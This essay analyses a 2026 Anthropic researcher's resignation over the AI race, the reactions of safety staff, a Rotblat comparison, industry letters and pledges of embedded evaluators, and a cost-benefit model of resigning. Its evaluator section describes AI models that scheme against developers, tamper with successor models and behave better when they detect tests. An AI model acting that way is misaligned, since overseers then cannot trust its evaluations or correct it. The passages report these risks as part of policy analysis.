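In November Coxon said that a chart of Anthropic's pretraining multipliers from the presentation to investors was a major factor in his leaving. The chart runs to October 2026, a month after he resigned, so he had presumably seen an earlier version or the data behind it. He thought the curve showed that algorithms are improving ever faster. He also wrote that Anthropic could now retrain Mythos, the model that brought a jump in capability that spring, with a fraction of the original computing power.

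Outsiders can't check this from the chart. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the positions of the points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of MIT said the footnote made the chart empty of content, while a former Anthropic employee replied that it was routine legal language. Coxon says he would like to discuss the absolute figures but won't break his confidentiality agreement.

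Better pretraining methods can also make a pause harder to enforce, because a secret project that learned them would need fewer chips to catch up.

Pretraining by itself doesn't seem very likely to produce a hostile AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that pretraining alone creates a coherent misaligned model at roughly 1–5%, down from his earlier estimate of 5–10%. If he is right, the main danger of a job like Coxon's is that it lets every later stage of training start sooner and from a stronger model.

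The 80,000 Hours rule against speeding up AI applies straightforwardly to Coxon's old job, and he could have left it without deciding anything about safety work. But he also considered a safety job at Anthropic and told the company's managers about his concerns. He turned against the idea because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". That claim is much stronger and would apply to Carlsmith and Hubinger too. Coxon may be right that safety researchers are complicit, since their work helps make a product that keeps Anthropic competitive. But someone can be complicit and still do much more good than harm, so he needs a further argument.

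In a November interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon said he would ideally do safety research, but there wasn't enough time for it. He now considers AI "a political problem" and thinks only political action will slow the companies down.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger responded publicly the day after the resignation. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

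Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also replied. He said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Although the numbers are similar, Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey set no deadline.

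Hubinger kept his job. He doesn't explain why in his replies, but his earlier posts give some idea. In *evhub's shortform*, he asked what Anthropic should be doing differently, because one of his team's main responsibilities was to find where the company might be making safety mistakes. He said people could tell him that Anthropic should shut down, but that he had already heard that suggestion. In another comment, he called Anthropic "very good" and told readers to consider that he works there.

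Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests that the two men disagree about whether fear of a less careful rival is a good enough reason to continue. That may be true, but Hubinger didn't write that. Like Carlsmith, he could doubt that Anthropic should be in the race and still think his own work there lowers the risk.

A clearer disagreement may be about how much time is left. If superintelligence is two years away and alignment needs ten, one more alignment researcher can do very little, and Coxon is right to spend his time on politics. If a few good ideas could still be enough to solve alignment in time, leaving Anthropic means giving up one of the best places to find them.

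Coxon also disagrees with Anthropic about the value of being ahead. In November he called for a pause in developing the most advanced models during 2027, so that competitors could catch up. Anthropic's strategy requires a careful company to stay at the frontier, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. Coxon's proposal makes sense if it leads to a general halt, which he seems to hope for, or if whichever company starts recursive self-improvement first is likely to lose control of it, which he seems to believe.

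### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before it had built the first atomic bomb. He explained his reasons in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. When he first realised that a bomb might be possible, he tried to put the idea out of his mind. He later persuaded himself that Germany might build one, and that only an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using it. He never intended anyone to use the Allied bomb.

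Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project. Rotblat no longer had his reason for working on the bomb, so he asked to leave. By then he had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He wrote that the most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

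His example suggests that people who work at a frontier developer because "others will build it" should ask what would make that reason lapse. It would lapse if the others stopped, or signed a treaty that inspectors could enforce. It would also lapse if the others turned out to be less dangerous than people thought, as happened with the German bomb project, which the Allies had overestimated. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

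The reason can also lapse while every rival is still racing, if the careful company finds that it can't control superintelligence much better than they can. Let *w* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful company gets there first, and *r* the risk if a rival does. Suppose that by competing, the company raises its own chance of being first by *q*, but adds *a* to the overall risk by speeding everyone up. Competing makes the world safer only if

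*q* × (*r* − *w*) > *a*.

Carlsmith's imaginary figures are 60% for *r* and 50% for *w*. If *q* is 30% and *a* is one percentage point, competing lowers the risk by 3 points and raises it by 1, so it is worth doing. If *w* were 59%, competing would lower the risk by only 0.3 points and still raise it by 1. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is some evidence that *r* and *w* are closer than the company hopes, though a company without a plan might still be more likely than its rivals to notice trouble and stop.

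The comparison with Rotblat fails in at least three ways. He feared a single rival, and intelligence officers could find out whether it had given up. AI has many developers, and investors can fund another if one stops, so an employee who waits for all of them to stop will probably wait for the rest of her career.

Coxon's rivals were racing as hard as ever when he left, so he was rejecting the justification for his work, whereas Rotblat had accepted his own until the facts changed. In this respect Coxon is closer to Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, who refused to work on the bomb at all.

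The technologies also differ. A government can build an atomic bomb as a deterrent and never use it, but a superintelligence that nobody can control may be dangerous as soon as its developers run it, even if they built it only because they feared someone else's.

Rotblat agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues. The project continued without him, and less than eight months later the United States bombed Hiroshima. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. Coxon, by contrast, tried to use his resignation itself to pressure the companies.

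### The July letter

Many people who shared some of Coxon's fears had already tried to change the industry without leaving it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr, it said that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. It also warned about competitive pressure, which makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

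The employees asked for the means to slow down later, a smaller request than asking their employers to slow down now. This probably helped them get so many signatures, because someone who thought a pause would be premature could still want one to be possible.

The employees' bosses also signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI. Their signatures gave it more authority than a petition from junior staff would have had, but they also make it hard to tell whether the staff were pressuring their leaders or agreeing with them. OpenAI's staff had backed their 2023 letter with a threat to leave. No such threat appears in reports of the July letter, and signing it required no immediate action from the leaders.

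Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Two days later, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time. So people can infer little from an executive's signature about what the company will do before a joint slowdown.

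### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do it too.

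The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), explains why this matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done serious damage, such as tampering with its successor. Testers who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better during tests. Apollo argues that final tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

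Access for evaluators isn't enough. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build. It proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient question and announce that it had passed.

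On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei and Altman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it only encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This is much weaker than employee-like access, since a company could meet this standard by hiring an accounting firm to review a few documents.

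The accord brought in companies that had not made Amodei's pledge, but it also allowed a company that had made the pledge to keep an easier promise instead.

### What the companies have done since October

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

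Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team of six is far too small. Anthropic had compared evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. With employee-level access, the METR team also has to read an employee-level volume of documents while designing its own tests. Krell still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing and calls it a pilot. Six people who choose what to investigate can find important faults, but they can't show that the parts of the company they didn't examine are safe.

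OpenAI had tried something similar before anyone made a pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, for the review that later described weaknesses in its monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and didn't let their devices leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal what it had removed.

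On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, so for now it seems to have chosen the easier of the two promises to fulfil. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to something stronger.

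| Promise | Progress by early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | METR's team began receiving it in October | Six people can examine only a small part of the company |
| OpenAI does the same | Agreements with four groups in November | Less access than Altman pledged |
| Companies that signed the accord work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI have arrangements in place | Voluntary, and says little about access |
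| Companies coordinate their pace | OpenAI has published data on its pretraining progress and proposed limits | Still a proposal |

The last promise is the one that would slow AI down, and it has made the least progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released two new models. Evaluators could still help bring about an agreement. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could give each company evidence about the others, and so build the kind of trust that makes cooperation more likely in Askell and colleagues' model.

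Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. If OpenAI's staff are now afraid to, as two of the safety researchers it dismissed have said, evaluators will learn less from them, however much access the contract provides.

### Whether the resignation caused any of this

The order of events makes Coxon look very influential. He resigned on a Tuesday, and by Saturday two chief executives had promised to let in outside evaluators. CNBC noted that Amodei's essay came after researchers had left his company and voiced concerns.

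But most of what Amodei proposed was already under way. He had signed the July letter, and Anthropic had called in August for the industry to coordinate its pace. METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI had finished its trial with METR and Redwood Research four weeks before Coxon resigned, and Apollo Research had been preparing embedded evaluations over the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had frightened people throughout the industry, including Coxon, and could explain much of what they did next.

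So Coxon almost certainly didn't give Amodei the idea. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish sooner or promise more, since it is hard for a company to stay quiet when its head of alignment science has just agreed with its most famous critic. Only people inside Anthropic could know whether he did, and even they might not.

The July letter is also hard to credit with particular results. It probably made calling for a slower pace easier for Amodei and Altman, because they could show that many employees at rival companies wanted the same option. But the pledges were about evaluators, while the letter's main request was for a way to slow down.

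The resignation had clearer effects on politics. On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes the bills Menin wants to pass, including one giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay and another requiring outside checks on some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" might help for a while but that the frontier had to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). These politicians may well have wanted the same laws anyway, but Coxon gave them a witness and a much larger audience.

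Much of that was luck. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people said much the same thing. He credits the reach of Coxon's announcement and the political moment more than the argument. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical and writes in Interconnects that fear sells and that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg".

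Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which helped people to believe him, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called the OpenAI shares "blood money", then explained why he still had them by saying, "I like money, bro." After a few days of ridicule he promised to donate everything they earn him to AI safety organisations, without saying which. He was attacking OpenAI as well, so the shares gave him a financial reason to soften his criticism. People still used them as an easy way to dismiss him, and anyone planning a similar protest should probably decide what to do with their shares first.

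Employees thinking of following Coxon can estimate whether it would be worth it. Suppose that a resignation with as much publicity as his raises the chance of a coordinated slowdown by half a percentage point, and that a slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by two points. It then lowers the risk by

0.005 × 2 = 0.01 points,

which is as much as the hopeful estimate in the section on career advice for a safety researcher's work over five years. But if only one resignation in twenty gets that much attention, the expected benefit is 0.0005 points. These inputs are guesses, like the earlier ones.

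Even this small benefit gives a pretraining researcher a reason to go public, and she would have a reason to leave without it. On the earlier figures, five years of average capabilities work adds about 0.0009 points of risk, so she may do more good by stopping the work than by protesting, at least if her employer can't easily replace her. A safety researcher whose work lowers the risk by a net 0.0091 points would give up far more risk reduction by resigning than she could expect to gain from the publicity. On these numbers, Coxon was right to leave, and Hubinger is right to stay unless his research is much less useful than he hopes.
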